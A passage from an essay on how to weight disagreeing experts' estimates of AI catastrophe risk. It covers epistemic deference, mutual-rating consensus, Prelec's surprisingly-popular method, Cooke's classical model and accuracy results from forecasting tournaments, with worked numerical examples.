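Strict independence seems to require giving weight to absurd views. Christensen imagines meeting a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. The man disputes so many ordinary beliefs that a passer-by who set them all aside would have no grounds left for judging him unreliable. By the same reasoning, an organiser would have to give weight to someone certain that a chatbot will kill everyone next Tuesday, if that person also rejected everything the organiser believes about computers, evidence and sanity.

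Christensen replies that this follows only if people must defer to anyone they can't independently show to be less reliable. He prefers a rule that people defer to someone only as far as they have independent reason to think that person is reliable. The passer-by has no such reason to trust the man in the foil hat, so he doesn't have to defer to him. Safety researchers and sceptical academics have each produced technical work that the other side can respect. This gives each group some reason to think the other is reliable, so each should give the other's views some weight.

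This seems the right way to exclude cranks, but it doesn't provide a number, and Christensen admits that nobody has a general formula for how far to move toward another person's view. His rule also requires less movement as a disagreement widens, because there is less common ground for judging anyone reliable. The two sides of the AI debate may therefore have to adjust their views least on the questions where they disagree most. The wording of Independence is also disputed. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to the original and to a revised version, and then defends a third.

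### Fields where only experts recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields in which people need expertise to tell who else has it. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't test its results, either directly or through another field that relies on them. Axe-throwing isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics isn't one either. Few people can judge a physicist's work directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely islands.

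Machine learning isn't an island either, since anyone can try a chatbot. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is much closer to being one, though it has links to testable work. Safety researchers also make claims about existing systems, such as whether a model will resist being switched off, and other researchers can check those claims. A good record on them is a reason to trust safety researchers about today's systems, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction. Nguyen calls such a near-island a "cognitive swamp".

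When a subject has no independent test of expertise, people have to judge experts with the same abilities they want the experts to correct. Someone who starts out slightly too worried about AI will find worried writers more insightful, trust them on the next question, and become more worried still. Someone who starts out too relaxed can drift the other way. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

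People cannot settle their disputes by agreeing on a credential when they are on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. In Nguyen's example, libertarians and progressives accept the same people as economists but trust different ones. Similarly, both sides of the AI debate recognise Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as experts on neural networks but disagree about which of them to believe about the danger.

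Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on a "cognitive island", a subject where it takes expertise to recognise experts. Someone with some ability can recognise a more capable person, even one she often disagrees with, if that person's arguments keep changing her mind. A researcher worried about AI catastrophe could therefore identify which sceptics are worth listening to.

### Letting the groups rate each other

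If experts can recognise each other, their ratings of one another could set the weights. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a procedure for this in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner defended a similar one in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). Each person or group divides a total weight of 1 among all the participants, including itself. Everyone then replaces their estimate with an average of all the estimates, weighted by their own ratings, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

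Say that safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and AI researchers put it at 5%. The safety researchers give themselves a weight of 0.9 and the AI researchers 0.1. The AI researchers give themselves 0.8 and the safety researchers 0.2. After one round, the safety researchers' estimate is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%, and the AI researchers' is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%. The gap shrinks by 30% each time:

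| Round | Safety researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| After many rounds | 18.3% | 18.3% |

In general, if the safety researchers give the AI researchers a weight of a, and get a weight of b in return, the consensus is

(b × 25% + a × 5%) / (a + b)

Each group's influence depends on how much weight it receives from the other group, relative to how much it gives that group. If the AI researchers raise their weight on themselves from 0.8 to 0.95, b falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the consensus drops to 11.7%. Their share of the influence doubles from one third to two thirds, although they have produced no new evidence.

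A group therefore gains influence over the consensus by giving its own estimate more weight, and the other group can regain influence the same way. If the safety researchers raise their self-weight to 0.975, the consensus returns to 18.3%. If one group gives itself a weight of 1 and the other gives it any weight at all, the consensus becomes the first group's estimate. If both groups give themselves a weight of 1, their estimates never move from 25% and 5%.

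Mutual weighting is still circular, because the ratings can depend on the disputed opinions. The safety researchers may give themselves a weight of 0.9 because they know more about the risk, or because they think anyone who says 5% must be confused. Christensen's principle rules out the second reason, but the procedure accepts the weight in either case.

Goldman adds that Lehrer and Wagner's model gives weight to every respected person, even one who only copies someone else. Suppose the safety researchers split into two organisations with identical opinions, and the AI researchers give each a weight of 0.2 and keep 0.6 for themselves. The consensus rises from 18.3% to 21% because the same opinion now counts twice.

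Forbidding people to rate themselves doesn't work with two groups, because each would have to adopt the other's estimate and they would swap estimates endlessly. An organiser could instead ask each side to name the opponents it most respects, and give all the nominees equal weight. This would remove the reward for stubbornness and use the kind of recognition Nguyen describes. But each side would probably nominate opponents who partly agree with it, so the panel would lean towards intermediate estimates, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

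### Credentials fixed in advance

An organiser can publish the rules for choosing experts before collecting any answers, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. The organiser then can't drop people for giving unwelcome answers. But organisers already know that attendees of the Summit on Existential Security will give a much higher estimate than authors at AI conferences, so they can still largely determine the result by writing rules that favour one group.

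Setting the required credentials in advance doesn't correct for who entered each field or what the people who award the credentials believe. Having a worried researcher and a sceptic write the selection rules together would help, since neither would accept a credential that obviously favoured the other's side. If they couldn't agree, the organiser could publish an estimate under each person's rules, so that readers could see how much the rules change the result.

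### Knowledge tests that both sides accept

Experts could be selected with a test instead of by their credentials. Each side might write half the questions and strike out any from the other side that assume a conclusion. "What does the theory of instrumental convergence predict?" would be allowed, because a sceptic can answer it without believing the theory. "Why will advanced AI resist being switched off?" would be struck out because it assumes that AI will resist. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested a harder exercise, the ideological Turing test, in which people explain their opponents' position so well that readers can't tell them from real supporters.

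Such tests can identify experts only in the weaker of two senses that Goldman distinguishes. He separates a field's primary questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the weak sense knows the answers to the secondary questions, while an expert in the strong sense is also largely right about the primary ones. The tests can't identify experts in the strong sense because nobody can write an answer key for the primary questions without settling the dispute.

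The people who pass may also be unusually worried about AI. Most people who can explain astrology in detail are probably believers, because few others bother to learn it, so a panel chosen by a fair test on astrology would mostly endorse it. Suppose again that 900 researchers say 2% and 100 say 30%, an average of 4.8%. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second pass a test on the literature of AI risk, the average among those who pass is 13.2%, even if studying the subject changed nobody's mind.

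Questions about machine learning would instead favour other respondents over safety researchers, who knew its concepts slightly less well in Field's survey. The mix of questions would therefore partly determine the estimate. Still, a test is fairer than selecting by job title, because a sceptic can study for it and pass without changing her mind.

### Predicting other people's answers

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed looking for knowledge without an answer key by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this into a simple rule: choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

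Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because Philadelphia is more famous. On average, people predict that 86.5% will say yes and 13.5% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, far more than predicted, the rule correctly picks "no", although a majority vote would have picked "yes".

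Prelec's method differs from the reciprocal scoring in the XPT, which rewarded forecasters for predicting the group's answer. The method can favour a minority, provided its members know they are in the minority. For example, a researcher who says 25% and correctly expects others to say 5% would not be penalised for giving an unusual answer.

On AI risk, however, the result could reflect the field's reputation more than the danger. Suppose ESPAI's respondents had predicted that only 30% of them would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Since 47% actually did, concern would count as surprisingly popular, whether or not it was justified. Now that AI Impacts has published the 47%, respondents in a future survey could look it up, and concern would no longer be more popular than they predicted.

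Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) adapted the idea to probabilities by giving more weight to people whose own forecast is further from the one they expect of others. When probabilities are small, the pooled estimate depends heavily on how the organiser measures that distance. Suppose three people say 1%, 5% and 25%, and each expects the others to average 5%. In percentage points, their distances are 4, 0 and 20, which gives a pooled estimate of 21%, about twice the plain mean of 10.3%. If the organiser measures distance in the logarithm of the odds, the estimate is 13.7%. Measuring in percentage points favours pessimists because an answer below 5% is at most five points away from the expected average, while an answer above it can be much further away.

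Prelec's method works best when informed people know what everyone else knows and something more. People who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital also understand why others say Philadelphia, while the others don't realise they are missing anything. But in the AI debate, each side thinks it is the informed one. Many safety researchers believe that sceptics haven't understood the arguments, while many sceptics believe they have understood them and found the flaw. If both sides predict each other's answers correctly, we can't tell from their predictions which is right.

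## Whether past accuracy can set the weights

For decades, engineers and volcanologists have used the mathematician Roger Cooke's method to weight experts by their accuracy on seed questions. Enough outcomes from the 2022 XPT are now known for a first test of people who forecast AI risk.

### How Cooke's method sets weights

Cooke named his method the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the steps. The organiser asks experts about unknown quantities and mixes in seed questions. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers mark off four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

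The calibration score measures how well the true values of the seed questions fit those probabilities. If there are N seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i and pᵢ is the probability the expert gave it, the mismatch is

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. The organiser can calculate it because D would then approximately follow a known distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom).

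An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving enormous intervals, so the method also rewards narrow ones. Let rᵢ be the share of the whole possible range that interval i covers. The information in one answer is then

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Suppose experts are asked to predict an AI system's score on a test marked out of 100. An expert who says 60, 70 and 80 gets an information score of 1.16 on that question, while one who says 20, 60 and 95 gets 0.10. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the questions.

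An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The organiser picks the cut-off that makes the pool itself score best on the seed questions. Here are three imaginary experts with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
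| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Carla's 90% intervals missed the true value six times out of ten. Her answers are three times as informative as Ana's, but her calibration score is more than 400 times lower, so she would have almost no influence even without the cut-off. Overconfidence like hers is common. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

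The difference between Ana's and Ben's scores means much less. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gets Ben's score instead of Ana's only because four of his medians are exactly right and the rule counts a value equal to the median as below it.

Cooke's method is also hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because he built it for quantities and a catastrophe by 2100 is a single yes-or-no event. He proposed another version for events, in which experts put each event into a probability bin, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the AI experts' 3% would both go into the lowest bin. According to Hanea and Nane, analysts have rarely used this version, and it needs many more seed questions. They also advise asking seed questions in the same format as the real ones, since people who do well at one kind of task may do badly at another.

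### Tests against equal weights

Cooke and Goossens compared the method with equal weighting in 45 expert panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. The weighted pool beat both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. Equal weights came first only once, in a panel on ammonia. But these comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, which makes any method look more accurate than it is.

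Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the weights would perform on new questions, and whether the scoring gives experts a reason to be honest on each one. For example, an expert whose intervals contain all ten true values, five on each side of her medians, gets a calibration score of 0.55, while Ana gets 0.83 with two misses. Someone who expected to capture all ten could therefore gain by deliberately misplacing an interval or two. Cooke and Goossens claim only that honest answers score best over a large number of questions.

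Clemen tested the weights on fresh questions by leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the rest, and scoring the pool on the omitted question. The weighted pool did better than an equally weighted one in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on more studies and found a significant advantage for the weights in their 2008 paper, but none in their 2009 paper.

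Cooke objected that testing accuracy-based weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a fair coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, which makes their pooled probability 50%. If the organiser leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 32%. Leaving out a head favours the second expert by the same ratio, so the pool gives the actual result of every toss 32%, when equal weights would have given it 50%.

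Later tests held back more questions at once. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews these tests and adds another, on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In the largest test, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies.

| How the test divided the seed questions | Comparisons | Weighted pool ahead |
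|---|---|---|
| One question left out at a time (2008) | 14 | 9 |
| Panels with many questions split in half (2008) | 26 | 20 |
| Every possible division (2014) | 62 | 45 |
| 80% to set the weights, 20% to test them (2017) | 33 | 26 |

If the two methods were equally good, a result like the last one would occur about once in a thousand tries. Cooke has an obvious interest in the result, but the evidence that the weights help on fresh questions from the same field is fairly strong. The size of the benefit is less impressive, since the weighted pool's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight pool's on the questions that had set the weights, but only 1.4 times on fresh questions. In one study, the weighted pool scored less than half as well as the equal-weight one.

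Colson and Cooke found that the weighted pools outperformed the equal-weight pools on fresh questions because they were twice as informative, although their calibration was somewhat worse. This is valuable to an engineer who needs a tight range for a leak rate, but much less useful to someone who wants a single probability of extinction, which has no range to narrow.

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably, and that only controlled experiments could settle the matter. In reply to critics, Hanea and Nane note that part of the field still rejects performance weighting, but say that nobody has identified a principle of rational group decision that it violates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of a performance-weighted pool improved predictions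 by 43% compared with averaging the experts' medians, and that the median of an equal-weight pool improved them by 29%. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from combining the experts' whole distributions, which an organiser can do without scoring anybody.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Plain averages of forecasts often beat weighted averages that should in theory be better, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. This happens largely because the organiser has to estimate the weights, and estimates from a few questions are mostly noise.

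Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors with variances v₁ and v₂. The best weight for the first is w* = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), and using some other weight w adds

(w − w*)² × (v₁ + v₂)

to the pool's expected squared error. Say the second forecaster's variance is 50% larger. The best weight for the first is then 0.6, so equal weights are off by 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an organiser who estimates the weight from n seed questions will typically be off by about 0.48/√n. With ten questions that is 0.15, so the careful organiser does worse than one who never looked at the scores. It takes about 23 questions just to draw level.

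Weighting by accuracy helps when some experts are much worse than others and the seed questions reveal which ones. If one of two forecasters has four times the other's variance, the best weight for the better forecaster is 0.8. Equal weights are off by 0.3, while a weight estimated from ten questions is typically off by only 0.1. Cooke's panels often included experts who were much worse than others. In the 33 newer studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

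Even then the weights can be unstable. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single seed question could change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15. When the scores are close or there are few questions, equal weighting is the safer choice on accuracy alone, and it is also neutral between respondents.

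### The first 38 answers from the XPT

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that apparently counts each deadline separately. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile.

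So the results justify giving the public less weight on questions like these, but not favoring superforecasters over experts or the reverse. Individual participants also failed to beat two trivial rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the better group could have.

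The near tie conceals large errors in opposite directions. These are the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
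| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

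An organiser who used only the AI questions would give the experts more weight, but how much more depends on how many separate surprises there were. One natural rule makes each group's weight proportional to the probability it gave to what happened. If the four results were independent, the probabilities multiply, and the experts get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But faster progress in language models than people expected probably explains all four results. If they are counted as a single surprise, using each group's average probability across the four, the experts get only 2.5 times the weight. The weighted average of the two groups' median probabilities of extinction by AI by 2100 is 3.0% with the first set of weights, 2.3% with the second and 1.7% with equal weights.

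Scores from 2022 may also penalise people for opinions they have since given up. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. In the XPT, which used a different definition, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did.

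Forecasters may still keep underestimating AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

### Worried forecasters and the events of 2025

People who expect disaster from AI might also exaggerate what it can do. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of a site about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance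 of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
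| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents intended. These worried forecasters did not systematically exaggerate AI's progress. Their forecasts were too low on three of the five benchmarks, close on FrontierMath, and too high only on SWE-bench. They also underestimated the industry's revenue by almost half. Their largest overestimate was of how much other people would worry.

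The survey respondents' accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe. They had to forecast over a much shorter period than XPT participants did, and they had an easier starting point because AI's rapid progress was already obvious. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than people who expected them by then, but the difference could be chance.

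### Two readings of a missing correlation

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk separately for various risks. Every correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

Read at face value, this makes accuracy weights pointless for the XPT. When n people's weights sum to 1, the weighted average differs from the plain average p̄ by

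Σ wᵢpᵢ − p̄ = n × Cov(w, p)

where Cov(w, p) is the covariance between people's weights and their probabilities. If that is zero, the weighted pool equals the unweighted one. On this reading, optimists can't claim that better forecasters share their view, and neither can pessimists.

On the other reading, the test was too crude to detect a connection that may exist. A score from 38 questions is partly luck. If only a share R of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, the observed correlation will be about √R times the true one. With R = 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14, just below the 0.15 or so needed for statistical significance even with all 169 participants.

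The mix of questions could also have hidden a connection between accuracy and estimates of extinction. People who expected little change did better on many of the questions, as they tend to on short-term questions, but probably did worse on those about AI benchmarks. If expecting little change also lowers people's estimates of extinction, the two kinds of question would push the correlation in opposite directions, and their effects could cancel out.

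The second reading seems more plausible to the extent that it explains why no difference appeared, but the organiser can't set weights from a possible correlation of unknown sign. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99/0.91).

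### How many catastrophes a test would need

Scoring people directly on catastrophes would avoid these problems, but it would take many catastrophes, or at least many occasions when one might have happened. Suppose one forecaster gives each event in a series of independent, comparable events a 10% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. Each event that doesn't happen favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to one (0.99/0.90), while each one that does happen favours the first by ten to one.

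If the true chance is q and the rival forecast is r, the average evidence from one event, in natural logarithms, is

K = q ln(q / r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − r))

Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The evidence will favour the right forecaster by 20 to one after about ln 20 / K events on average, where K is the average gain per event in the log odds favouring that forecaster. If 10% is right, K is 0.144 and it takes about 21 events. If 1% is right, K is 0.071 and it takes about 42. The XPT medians for extinction are closer to zero, at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Reaching the same odds would take about 83 events if the experts are right and 160 if the superforecasters are.

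There is no series of past outcomes against which to score forecasts of AI catastrophe. A single century without a catastrophe would favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by only 1.1 to one, which should hardly change anybody's mind.

### Do the seed questions resemble the target?

Any weights based on accuracy therefore depend on whether skill at the seed questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. Cooke and Goossens call this the key question about seed variables. Experts' performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict their performance in their own field, so Cooke and Goossens's method needs seed questions from the field itself. Toxicologists can base such questions on measurements from animals, even though they can't poison people to find out how dangerous a substance is.

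Hanea and Nane show how closely seed questions should ideally match the quantity being estimated. In their example, past *Salmonella* outbreaks in certain Dutch provinces make good seed questions for estimating infections in those provinces, but count as coming from an adjacent subject if the aim is to estimate infections in the whole country. By that standard, scores on a mathematics benchmark are very remote from human extinction. Questions about whether AI systems resist shutdown, or how companies respond to serious incidents, would be nearer, but they still concern systems that people can control.

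Some direct evidence suggests that forecasting skill fades when the type of question changes. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, but at the time a good record on ordinary questions would have been a poor guide to performance on conditional ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and says that extending track records to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

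An organiser can make the assumption explicit. Let t be the probability that skill on the seed questions carries over, and suppose the two groups deserve equal weight if it doesn't. A group that earns weight w on the seed questions should then get

t × w + (1 − t) × ½

If AI experts earn 90% of the weight on AI milestones, and the organiser thinks there is a 20% chance that this skill carries over to extinction, they should get 58% of the weight on extinction. The pool of the two XPT medians then rises from 1.7% under equal weights to 1.9%, whereas giving experts the full 90% would raise it to 2.7%. But the chance that skill carries over is itself a guess about AI risk that nobody can check, and people will tend to choose a high value when the seed questions favour their side.

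If an organiser can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on performance weights and choosing a different goal, such as a census of what experts believe or a panel with equal representation for each interested group.

Past accuracy could still inform part of the estimate. Suppose one group gives a 40% chance that AI will surpass people this century and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 80% and 10%. Weighting the groups equally on both parts gives 60% × 6% = 3.6%. If the second group has been much better at forecasting AI progress, the organiser might give it 90% of the weight on the first part only, which gives 76% × 6% ≈ 4.6%. Giving it 90% on both parts would raise the estimate to 7.0%, but that assumes people who were right about how fast AI improves are also right about how dangerous it will be.
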